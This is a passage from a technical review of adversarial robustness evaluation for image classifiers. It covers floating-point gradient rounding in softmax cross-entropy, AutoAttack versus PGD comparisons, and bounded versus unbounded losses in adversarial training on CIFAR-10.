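*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes how standard software rounds the gradient to zero in two stages. Let $m$ be the labelled logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others, so that the labelled class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, adding $e^{-m}$ to 1 has no effect once $m$ exceeds about 16.6. The program then computes $p$ as exactly 1 and the gradient of the labelled logit, $p-1$, as exactly 0. This happens, for example, when the labelled logit is 9 and the two others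 are -9. The gradients of the other logits don't depend on adding a tiny number to 1, so they stay nonzero until $m$ reaches about 88.

Between these two limits the gradient is nonzero but wrong. An attack that follows it changes the image to raise the wrong logits, regardless of the effect on the correct one. If brightening a pixel raises the strongest wrong logit by one unit and the correct logit by three, the attacker should darken the pixel, but the rounded gradient points towards brightening it. Above the second limit every component is zero and the attack doesn't move.

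In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) calculated that an attack's gradient becomes exactly zero when the gap between the two largest logits reaches 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision. Their half-precision limit and Barron and colleagues' first limit for single precision are both about $24\log 2$, but they have different causes. The smallest positive half-precision number is $2^{-24}$, which is also the size at which a number added to 1 is lost in single precision.

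*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) also derives the figure of 103.28 and separates the two faults experimentally. The researchers kept all logit gaps at or below 100, so that no gradient could underflow to zero, and the sudden jumps in training loss that they were studying continued. Those jumps came from the first fault, in which a small number disappears when added to 1. (Barron and colleagues' figure of 88 is lower than 103 because single-precision numbers start losing digits below about $10^{-38}$, before they reach zero.)

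Ordinary training can push a network's margin $m$ past the first limit, 16.6. Barron and colleagues trained small Transformers on modular arithmetic with AdamW, a common optimizer. With weight decay, the margin levelled off near $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant in the optimizer. This is 18.4 at the default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. Without weight decay, the margin kept growing.

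The margin levels off there because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks in proportion to $e^{-m}$. The gradient of the Lq loss shrinks at the same rate when $p$ is near 1, so networks trained with it should reach similar margins. The squared-error gradient shrinks like $e^{-2m}$, which by the same reasoning limits the margin to only about 9.2. Rounding should therefore inflate the measured robustness of a cross-entropy network more than that of a squared-error network, so it is unlikely to explain Saito and Roy's gain.

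### Rescaling the logits

Croce and Hein give the clearest demonstration of the rounding problem. They took a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained with another defence and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. This changes none of the network's decisions, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. They then attacked 1,000 test images using 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy and a budget of 0.031.

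Yu and Xu found that the gaps between the network's two largest logits ran into the thousands, far above the limit of 103 beyond which the gradient rounds to zero in single precision. With these logits, the gradient was exactly zero for nearly every pixel value, and PGD had almost no effect. When the logits were scaled down, the same attack gave a much more accurate result. On the full test set, the unscaled network classified 81.30% of the original images correctly and 79.67% after APGD on cross-entropy, but only 40.22% after AutoAttack. APGD on cross-entropy therefore missed about 96% of the vulnerable images that AutoAttack found.

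An attacker can choose the scale of the logits automatically. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) multiply the logits by a factor $c$ before softmax. The useful part of the gradient is then proportional to $c(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the true-class probability after rescaling. The rounding error has a fixed upper limit, about $2^{-23}$ in single precision, so it is smallest relative to the gradient when $c(1-p_c)$ is largest. This product approaches zero when $c$ is very small, and also when $c$ is very large, because $1-p_c$ vanishes. With two classes, the best $c$ makes the gap between the rescaled logits about 1.28. Yu and Xu had earlier arrived at a gap of 1 by experiment. The newer method recalculates $c$ before every step.

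Yu and colleagues ran each attack for 100 steps. The table shows accuracy in percent for four CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with a different defence. The last column is RobustBench's result for AutoAttack, which needed at least 4,900 steps.

| Defence | Original images | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | PGD, rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets (Atzmon) | 81.3 | 79.1 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 39.8 |
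| TRADES | 84.9 | 55.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.3 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| MMA training | 83.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 39.8 |

Rescaling removes nearly all of the error for the first network. For TRADES and fast adversarial training, it lowers the measured accuracy by about two points, which Yu and colleagues also attribute to rounding. That explanation is less convincing because the TRADES network's logit gaps are below 10, where the rounding error is only about a thousandth of the gradient. When Yu and Xu attacked this network with PGD in half, single and double precision, they also measured almost the same robust accuracy each time, although double precision should have removed nearly all of the rounding error.

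A more likely reason is that rescaling changes the direction of the attack. Smaller logits spread the remaining probability more evenly over the wrong classes, so more of them influence the gradient. Replacing cross-entropy with another function of $p$ has no such effect. Rescaling doesn't help much with MMA training, where the measured accuracy stays seven points above the accuracy under AutoAttack. Yu and Xu themselves say that rounding is not the only reason gradient attacks fail.

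### A classifier trained on rewards

*Reinforcement Based Learning on Classification Task Could Yield Better Generalization* (Gupta, 2020) contains the most direct case of a bounded loss whose gain disappeared. Gupta treated classification as a game in which the network draws a class at random from its softmax probabilities and receives a reward of +1 if the class is correct and -1 if it is wrong. Training uses a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded choices more likely and punished ones less likely. For a chosen class $a$ with probability $P(a)$ and reward $R(a)$, the loss for one draw is $-R(a)\log P(a)$.

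Gupta doesn't present this as a bounded loss, but on average it is one. The expected reward is $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$. Averaging the policy gradient over all possible draws gives

$$\sum_a P(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log P(a) = \nabla p - \sum_{j\neq y}\nabla p_j = 2\,\nabla p$$

The last step holds because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1-p$. Maximising the expected reward is therefore the same as minimising $2(1-p)$, the MAE. The only difference is that each update depends on random draws, which adds noise to training.

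Gupta trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with this method and another with cross-entropy. Without adversarial training, the reward-trained network had higher accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 8/255, a gain Gupta plots but doesn't state as a number. However, AutoAttack defeated the reward-trained network "very easily", though Gupta doesn't give a percentage. The gain against FGSM, a one-step attack, therefore didn't show that the network would resist a stronger attack.

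FGSM more likely failed because it takes a single step, based only on the gradient at the original image, than because rounding made the gradient vanish. Gupta added a layer-normalisation step just before softmax to avoid misleading gradients. It rescales the ten logits of every image to the same spread. Unless the layer also learns a large multiplier, the gap between the largest logit and the rest cannot be much more than 3, which is far too small for the gradient to vanish.

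The result was different when Gupta trained both networks on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255. The table gives percent accuracy on test images.

| Training loss and epoch | Original images | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, epoch 220 | 52.9 | 37.7 | 30.4 |
| Cross-entropy, epoch 60 | 51.0 | 32.9 | 26.4 |
| Cross-entropy, epoch 220 | 59.1 | – | 18.0 |

The reward-trained network's lead over the best cross-entropy network shrank only slightly, from 4.8 points against FGSM to 4.1 against AutoAttack. Training the cross-entropy network on PGD images raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 27.8% at best, still below that of the reward-trained network. Part of the lead may come from the reward-trained network learning more slowly, since it was still improving at epoch 220, while the cross-entropy network peaked at epoch 60 and then got worse.

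This gain holds under AutoAttack, but both networks misclassify nearly half of the unaltered images, and Gupta chose the epochs by their accuracy on attacked test images. The same objective gave a false gain in ordinary training and a gain that survived AutoAttack in adversarial training, so the failure in ordinary training doesn't establish how a bounded loss affects adversarial training.

### Gains that depend on the protocol

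Weak attacks can also favour a whole set of training methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its main measure of adversarial robustness is the geometric mean of a network's accuracies against FGSM and ten-step PGD, each divided by its accuracy on unaltered images. Both attacks have a budget of 8/255. An appendix repeats the comparison with AutoAttack.

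This study's results show how large a false gain can be, but they do not test bounded losses, because the networks differ in their whole training method and not only in the loss. Each cell of the table gives the number for ordinary supervised training first, then the number for the changed method.

| Changed method | Pairs of models | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised start, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
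| Labelled and unlabelled images together | 13 | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| A1 recipe, 600 epochs | 19 | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 / 0.52 | 0.04 / 0.68 |

The first two gains disappear under AutoAttack. The A1 recipe is the closest to a change of loss, because it replaces the usual objective with a multi-label one, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It also changes the optimizer and how images are altered during training. Under FGSM and PGD it appears almost as effective as adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it scores 0.05, compared with 0.68 for adversarial training.

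Hesse and colleagues suggest that the A1 recipe moves the decision boundary away from the images. The AutoAttack result makes that hard to believe, because a more distant boundary should help against any attack within the same budget.

The two protocols are also not fully comparable. The adversarially trained networks score 0.68 under AutoAttack, which is higher than their score under FGSM and PGD. A stronger attack with the same budget should not produce a higher score, so AutoAttack probably had a smaller budget. If so, the other networks collapsed even though the attack was more constrained.

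Hesse and colleagues prefer their own measure because AutoAttack reduces nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 0.1, which leaves little to compare. They also point out that most of their conclusions are the same under both protocols. But a measure that separates these networks better is useful only if the differences reflect robustness. The two protocols' rankings of the 326 networks have a correlation of 0.64, so a network's rank depends considerably on the protocol.

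### Testing a model trained with a bounded loss

A tester can first check the gradients by running PGD from the same starting point on both the training loss and cross-entropy. If the training loss depends only on $p$, the two runs should produce the same images. A few pixels with near-zero gradients may differ, but a larger discrepancy means there is a rounding problem or a mistake in the code.

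The next step is to count how many pixel gradients are exactly zero for correctly classified images. In half-precision experiments, Yu and Xu found that attacks overestimated robust accuracy more when a larger share of their changes were zero. A high share of zeros suggests the attack has stalled, and the tester should divide the logits by a constant and run it again.

This count does not detect the first stage of the rounding problem, in which the gradient is wrong but not zero. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes a check that can detect it by adding up the gradients with respect to the logits, which sum to zero in exact arithmetic. If the computed sum is not zero, the software has probably rounded away the component for the labelled class. Barron and colleagues' corrected formula computes that component as $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, without first rounding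 $p$ to 1.

A cross-entropy attack can move in a poor direction even when its gradients are correct, so the tester also needs attacks on the margin between logits. Croce and Hein ran several versions of PGD on 43 networks. The best version left average robust accuracy at 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss. Changing the loss made much more difference than improving the step rule, which lowered the cross-entropy figure only to 54.0%.

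Targeted attacks, which try several wrong classes in turn, can succeed where an attack on the nearest class fails. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form of APGD on the DLR loss beat the untargeted form for 35 of 36 networks, by up to 12 points.

No single attack is reliable for every network, as three of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results show. Pang, Xu and colleagues trained the first two networks with a replacement for softmax cross-entropy. The third, by Xiao and colleagues, has outputs that jump as the image changes, so its gradients are of little use. The figures are percent accuracy.

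| Attack | Pang, ordinary training | Pang, adversarial training | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 80.9 | 79.3 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.5 | 57.1 | 40.0 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 0.0 | 43.5 | 32.3 |
| FAB, targeted | 0.0 | 44.1 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 35.8 | 49.7 | 20.4 |
| All four | 0.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |

The first network is the one mentioned earlier that AutoAttack fooled on every image, and the targeted DLR attack alone also fools it on every image. The second network is more robust because it was adversarially trained, but attacking it with cross-entropy still overstates its robust accuracy by almost 14 points.

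The third network shows why a query-based attack is necessary. Square Attack uses no gradients, so if it succeeds on images that survived the gradient attacks, the gradients were misleading. With 10,000 queries instead of 5,000, and ten restarts instead of one run, it reduced the third network's accuracy on 500 images to 8.0%. A failed Square Attack is much weaker evidence that a network is robust, because it left the first network with 35.8% accuracy even though gradient attacks on the logits fooled that network every time.

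Running an attack for more steps shows whether it has finished. If accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, the reported accuracy is too high. Varying the step size also helps, because Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, often at a poor result. They also tried steps of twice the perturbation budget, which are normally too coarse but worked best on a few networks, probably because the gradients were so uninformative that the attack did better as a kind of random search. Restarts from new random points test whether success depends on where the attack begins. If each restart fools the classifier on many additional images, there are probably more still to find.

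A budget sweep repeats the attack at increasing budgets. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give the same answer for all of them, so it can be right on at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set. A good attack should bring accuracy close to zero well before that budget. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is failing, and its results at small budgets are suspect too.

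In a transfer test, the tester attacks a second network with the same architecture, trained with cross-entropy, and gives the resulting images to the bounded-loss network. If these images fool the bounded-loss network when attacks using its own gradients failed, those attacks missed adversarial images that exist. Failure to transfer is weak evidence of robustness, because the two networks may be vulnerable to different images. The tester can then combine all the attacks as AutoAttack does.

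Even with strong attacks, a fair comparison with cross-entropy should use two networks with similar accuracy on unaltered images, since a network can gain robust accuracy by giving up some accuracy on unaltered images. In Gupta's experiment, the reward-trained network leads by 12.5 points in robust accuracy if both networks train for 220 epochs, but the cross-entropy network is six points more accurate on unaltered images. The lead is 4.1 points against the cross-entropy network from epoch 60, which nearly matches the reward-trained network's accuracy on unaltered images.

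The tester should also train each network several times with different random seeds, because a single pair of networks gives no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. With 10,000 test images and robust accuracies near 30%, the choice of test images alone gives the difference between two networks a standard error of about 0.6 points, and variation between training runs adds to this. Gupta's lead is well above 0.6 points, but a lead of one point would not be.

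## Bounded losses inside adversarial training

After adversarial training, Gupta's small reward-trained network still scored four points higher under AutoAttack than the one trained with cross-entropy. Larger studies mostly find that replacing cross-entropy or the related KL divergence with a bounded loss changes robust accuracy by about one point or less, and unbounded losses have produced gains of that size too.

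### Two places for the loss

Adversarial training uses a loss to make the attacked images (the inner step) and a loss to update the weights on them (the outer step). Replacing cross-entropy in the inner step with a loss that depends only on $p$ makes no difference to PGD, because the two gradients point in the same direction. The Lq loss depends only on $p$, so its whole effect comes from the outer step. Squared error and guided complement entropy also depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, so a researcher using them has to choose the loss for each step.

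An attack lowers the true-class probability $p$, and a bounded loss gives less weight than cross-entropy does to images with a low $p$. Suppose an attack lowers an image's $p$ from 0.8 to 0.2. Under cross-entropy, the magnitude of the gradient with respect to the true-class logit grows fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8. Under the Lq loss at $q=0.7$, it grows only from 0.17 to 0.26, because the loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient at $p=0.2$ by 0.32. Under $1-p$, it is 0.16 both before and after the attack, so the attacked image has no more influence than the original, even though it is harder to classify.

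The table gives the size of this gradient relative to its size at $p=0.5$. The squared-error values are for the case where one wrong class has all the remaining probability.

| $p$ after the attack | Cross-entropy | Lq, $q=0.7$ | $1-p$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
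| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Like the other bounded losses, squared error gives less weight to the images that the network classifies worst, but it also gives less weight to those it classifies confidently and correctly. An attacked image at $p=0.2$ still gets four times the weight of one at $p=0.8$, as under cross-entropy, so if squared error helps, the bound may not be the reason.

TRADES, one of the defences attacked in the previous section, gives the loss a further role. In the form that most later work uses, it minimises

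$$-\log p(x) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(x')\big)$$

Here $P(x)$ and $P(x')$ are the softmax probabilities for the original and attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $P(x')$ is from $P(x)$, and it has no upper limit. The first term of the loss trains the network on the original image, the second penalises any change in its output under attack, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. KL divergence equals cross-entropy when its first argument is a one-hot label, so replacing KL with a bounded measure in TRADES is the same kind of change as replacing cross-entropy with a bounded loss in ordinary adversarial training.

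### When the label no longer fits

The main argument for capping the loss concerns robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that stopping training early avoids much of this decline. Two later papers compare it to the memorisation of wrong labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues (2021) attribute the decline to the network memorising one-hot labels that are unsuitable for some attacked images. Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that the attack changes an image's true label probabilities, but training keeps the original label.

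A careful annotator might be nearly certain that a clear picture shows a cat, but after an attack might give "cat" a 70% chance and "dog" the other 30%. A network that learns to answer "cat" with certainty has then fitted a label that the attacked picture does not fully support. If fitting such labels causes robust overfitting, bounded losses should delay it, because they slow the memorisation of wrong labels.

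Genuine labelling errors would strengthen the case for bounded losses. If an image of a cat is labelled "dog", the inner step lowers the probability of "dog", possibly by making the image look more like a cat. The outer step then trains the network to classify this altered image as a dog. Cross-entropy gives such an image almost full weight.

The analogy with label noise has a weakness, because researchers choose the perturbation budget so that the correct class stays the same. An attacked image of a cat is still more likely to be a cat than a dog, so the label names the right class but is wrong to give it a probability of 100%. Noise tolerance does not correct this kind of error. Under the MAE, the ideal output is still the one-hot label that the network is supposedly wrong to memorise. Bounding the loss can therefore slow the fitting of these labels, but it does not give the network a better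 target.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, start from the same mismatch but reach a different remedy. The usual robust error compares the network's output on the attacked image with the true label probabilities of the original. They propose comparing it with the true probabilities of the attacked image itself. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, but the two errors are related. Let $R$ be the usual robust error, $R^*$ the proposed one, and $C$ the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over images. If a true distance measures all three, the triangle inequality gives

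$$|R - C| \;\le\; R^* \;\le\; R + C$$

Lowering $R$ from a high value lowers the upper limit on $R^*$. But once $R$ falls below $C$, the lower limit on $R^*$ starts to rise, because the network's output changes less across the permitted images than the true probabilities do. In a toy problem with one input number, where the true probabilities are known, $C$ was about 0.12. The proposed error $R^*$ fell at first, then began to rise when the usual error $R$ dropped below $C$.

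Pang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting, though not a conclusive one. If the problem is that the training loss becomes too low, the natural remedy is to stop reducing it at some point. A cap instead limits the influence of high-loss images.

### Giving misclassified images more weight

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduced MART, which gives more weight to images with a low true-class probability instead of capping their loss. It multiplies a KL term like the one in TRADES by $1-p$, where $p$ is the true-class probability of the unaltered image, so an image with $p=0.1$ gets nine times the multiplier of one with $p=0.9$. MART's other term is the sum of cross-entropy on the attacked image and a penalty on the strongest wrong class, both of which are unbounded.

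MART's gains depended heavily on the attack used to measure them. The published MART model for CIFAR-10 had a claimed robust accuracy of 65.04%, which Croce and Hein lowered to 56.29% with AutoAttack. A model of the same size by Carmon and colleagues, trained with a TRADES-style loss and extra images, fell only from 62.5% to 59.53%. MART's apparent lead of 2.5 points became a deficit of more than three. Solid gains would have been an argument against giving difficult attacked images less weight, and so against capping the loss, but losing that argument doesn't provide evidence for a cap.

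*NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) raises a different objection to the idea that wrong labels cause robust overfitting. The method assigns random wrong labels to some training images in each epoch, and increases their share when robust overfitting begins. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that this reduces robust overfitting. If wrong labels were the cause, adding more of them should make it worse.

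The objection is weaker than it looks, because a network cannot memorise wrong labels that change every epoch. NoiLIn's labels average out over epochs to a softer version of the one-hot label, which discourages excessive confidence under cross-entropy. This benefit depends on the loss being sensitive to noise. Under the MAE, evenly spread label errors leave the ideal output unchanged, so the added labels would not soften it. NoiLIn and a noise-tolerant loss are therefore partly incompatible responses to the same problem.

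### Squared error instead of KL divergence

Pang and colleagues ran the most informative test of a bounded loss in adversarial training, replacing KL divergence with squared error. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, using ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, and kept the model from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set. The figures below are percent accuracy, averaged over five runs.

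| Training method | Loss | Original images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Cross-entropy | 82.46 | 48.39 |
| PGD | Squared error | 82.13 | 49.41 |
| PGD | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 | 49.63 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47 | 49.14 |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 | 49.44 |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 | 49.57 |

With PGD training, squared error raises robust accuracy by one point, well above the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.27 points). With TRADES, robust accuracy rises by only 0.3 points, which may be chance, but accuracy on original images rises by two points. These modest improvements hold under AutoAttack, unlike the much larger ones reported without adversarial training.

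The clipping threshold, 0.4 for PGD training and 0.3 for TRADES, must be a floor below which training stops reducing the loss, rather than an additional cap. Before training, a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a squared error of 0.9 on every image, so a cap of 0.4 would remove nearly every gradient and training could not begin. A floor also fits the theory about $C$, and it shifts weight towards badly classified images, which is the opposite of what a cap does. Clipping adds only 0.1 to 0.2 points under AutoAttack.

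Pang and colleagues used different initial learning rates (the size of each training step) for the two losses, 0.05 for squared error and 0.1 for KL divergence. They chose these after a preliminary experiment that tried 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 for each loss and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD. Squared error beat cross-entropy by 1.6, 2.5 and 3.7 points at those three rates, respectively, so the difference in learning rates does not explain its advantage.

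### Seven bounded losses

The preliminary experiment also directly tests the cap, because Pang and colleagues trained the same network with six other bounded losses. The next table shows the results for each loss at the learning rate that gave it the highest accuracy under PGD. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric, bounded relative of the KL divergence.

| Loss | Upper limit | Original images | PGD, 10 steps |
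|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 80.59 | 54.63 |
| Cross-entropy | none | 82.74 | 53.02 |
| Square root of squared error | 1.41 | 77.98 | 52.74 |
| Squared MAE | 4 | 81.49 | 52.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 81.27 | 51.85 |
| MAE | 2 | 70.02 | 47.76 |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.83 | 68.50 | 46.49 |
| Largest difference from the label | 1 | 65.65 | 46.36 |

Only one of the seven bounded losses beats cross-entropy. With a one-hot label, the last five rows are all functions of $p$ alone, so an inner step with PGD would produce the same images with any of them as with cross-entropy. They isolate the effect of changing the weights in the outer step, and all five have lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy. (At the two lower learning rates, where cross-entropy does worse, a few of them lead it slightly.)

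The squared MAE equals $4(1-p)^2$, and squared error equals $2(1-p)^2$ if a single wrong class has all the remaining probability. In that case both losses have the same shape and reduce the weight of low-$p$ images in the same way. When several wrong classes share the remaining probability, squared error also depends on how they share it. Squared error reached 54.63% under PGD and the squared MAE 52.00%. Part of this gap may come from the scale of the loss or from variation between runs, since the table has no repeated runs. Still, the gap suggests that the gain comes from how squared error treats the wrong classes rather than from the cap.

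MAE also does poorly in ordinary training, where it underfits. Pang and colleagues give a similar reason for its poor result here, which is that the gradients of KL divergence concentrate on images the network has not yet learned, while those of plain distances do not. Squaring the distance restores some of this emphasis. The comparison therefore suggests that difficult attacked images should keep a good deal of weight, which is the opposite of the argument for capping the loss.

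Gupta had found the opposite for an objective equivalent to the MAE, but that experiment used a much smaller network, random updates and FGSM images in training. A small network that learns slowly may benefit from a loss even if a larger network cannot learn well with it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these conditions mattered.

### Larger networks and generated images

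Pang and colleagues also tested squared error in a stronger setting, using wide residual networks and a million extra training images from a diffusion model, which generates new pictures resembling those in a data set. They compared their results with the published results of Rebuffi and colleagues, who had used the same networks and generated images. Each table cell gives accuracy on the original images, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

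| Data and network | Rebuffi, KL | Squared error, $\beta=4$ | Squared error, $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 85.97 / 60.73 | 88.10 / 61.51 | 88.61 / 61.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 70 layers | 86.94 / 63.58 | 88.57 / 63.74 | 89.01 / 63.35 |
| CIFAR-100, 28 layers | 59.18 / 30.81 | 62.08 / 31.40 | 63.66 / 31.08 |
| CIFAR-100, 70 layers | 60.46 / 33.49 | 63.99 / 33.65 | 65.56 / 33.05 |

Bounded losses here mainly raise accuracy on original images, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Robust accuracy changes by less than one point in either direction. The comparison favours the KL models in one respect, because Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 800 epochs and Pang and colleagues for 400.

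Some of the gain may come from $\beta$ rather than squared error. When Pang and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 6 to 2 for the 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on original images rose from 86.64% to 89.28%, while robust accuracy stayed between 60.1% and 61.1%. At $\beta=6$, the squared-error network had almost the same robust accuracy as the KL network and led by only 0.7 points on original images. A fair test would try the same range of $\beta$ for both losses. Average robust accuracy at $\beta=4$ was 61.11%, somewhat below the 61.51% in the comparison with published models.

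### Guided complement entropy in the outer step

Guided complement entropy makes classifiers much more robust in ordinary training but adds almost no robustness in adversarial training. Chen and colleagues generated the adversarial images with cross-entropy and used guided complement entropy, with $\alpha=1/3$, only to train on them. They justified this choice by saying that PGD on cross-entropy is provably the best attack that uses only gradients. For deep networks, however, this claim rests on the experiments and conjecture of Mądry and colleagues.

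They attacked the trained networks with PGD on cross-entropy, using 100 steps on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. They did not use AutoAttack.

| Data and budget | Cross-entropy | Guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 83.67 | 83.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 41.50 | 41.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.08 | 12.93 | 13.16 |

The three gains amount to 18, 7 and 23 images on a test set of 10,000. Chen and colleagues present them as added robustness, but differences this small could easily arise by chance. Guided complement entropy had led by six points against the same PGD attack at 0.04 when both networks were trained on unaltered images. If the loss moved the decision boundary in a useful way, more of that lead would probably survive adversarial training.

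### Smooth adversarial losses

Two papers from 2023 improve on TRADES with losses that have no cap. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, combine a loss on the original image with a penalty on how far an attack can change the differences between logits:

$$\sum_{j\neq y}\Phi(z_y-z_j) \;+\; \nu \max_{x'} \|\Delta(x')-\Delta(x)\|$$

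Here $\Delta(x)$ is the list of differences between the correct logit and each wrong one, and $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The function $\Phi$ is logistic or exponential, so the first term grows without limit as the correct logit falls further below the wrong ones. The penalty is unbounded too, and their experiments use its square. They call the method PSAL.

Mao and colleagues keep the penalty but replace the first term with a comp-sum loss. They use $\tau=0.4$ in their experiments, which corresponds to $q=-0.6$ in the Lq formula. At $p=0.01$ this loss is 24.7, compared with 4.6 for cross-entropy. They report similar results with $\tau=1$, which is cross-entropy.

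Both papers compare their method with TRADES, using Gowal and colleagues' strong training recipe without extra images. The cells give accuracy on original images, under 40-step PGD on the margin loss, and under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Data and network | TRADES | PSAL | Comp-sum with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 84.33 / 55.92 / 55.19 | 86.07 / 57.12 / 55.66 | 84.50 / 57.28 / 55.79 |
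| CIFAR-10, 70 layers | 85.34 / 57.90 / 57.05 | 86.63 / 59.01 / 57.46 | 86.16 / 59.35 / 57.77 |
| CIFAR-100, 70 layers | 60.56 / 31.39 / 29.93 | 62.25 / 34.11 / 30.63 | 63.10 / 33.76 / 31.05 |
| SVHN, 34 layers | 93.03 / 61.01 / 57.84 | 94.31 / 63.12 / 58.08 | 93.98 / 62.97 / 58.13 |

The methods beat TRADES in every row, but their lead under AutoAttack is at most half their lead under PGD. On SVHN, PSAL's lead shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.2. Both groups chose the epoch with the highest validation accuracy under this same PGD attack, which may favour networks that resist PGD in particular.

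The remaining gains in robust accuracy, between 0.2 and 1.1 points, are about as large as those from squared error. Accuracy on original images also rises, as it did when Pang and colleagues used squared error in TRADES. So an unbounded loss can produce the same pattern of improvement. The designers started with a bounded margin loss in their theory, but for training they replaced it with an unbounded loss that is an upper bound on it, because the bounded version is harder to optimise.

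### A quadratic loss that also helps

The strongest evidence against the cap as the cause is a loss that grows faster than cross-entropy. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, designed it for fast adversarial training, which makes attacked images with a single gradient step to save time. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits and its curvature never exceeds 1/2. If an attack changes the logits by the vector $d$, the loss on the attacked image is therefore at most

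$$L(z) + d^{\top}\nabla_z L(z) + \frac{1}{4}\|d\|^2$$

where $z$ contains the logits of the original image. You and Lee minimise this upper limit instead of the cross-entropy of the attacked image. The first term is ordinary training, the second penalises changes that raise the loss, and the third penalises any change in the logits.

A two-class example shows how the penalties differ. Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 2 on the original image. One attack makes it trail by 2, and a stronger one makes it trail by 8. In each attack, the two logits move equally far in opposite directions.

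| Loss | Correct logit trails by 2 | Correct logit trails by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lq, $q=0.7$ | 1.11 | 1.42 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.13 | 8.00 |
| Quadratic upper limit | 2.60 | 13.82 |

Like Pang and colleagues, You and Lee trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They either used the quadratic loss throughout training or started with it and gradually switched to cross-entropy. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the original images, then accuracy under AutoAttack. All the methods except PGD use a single attack step.

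| Method | Cross-entropy | Quadratic throughout | Quadratic, then cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.53 / 48.33 | 80.24 / 49.91 | 82.78 / 49.02 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21 / 45.17 | 80.76 / 47.00 | 80.77 / 46.60 |
| FGSM-GA | 82.93 / 45.75 | 79.75 / 47.33 | 81.83 / 46.74 |
| FGSM-CKPT | 90.02 / 37.22 | 87.63 / 41.53 | 88.56 / 39.85 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48 / 48.41 | 80.45 / 48.35 | 81.56 / 48.58 |
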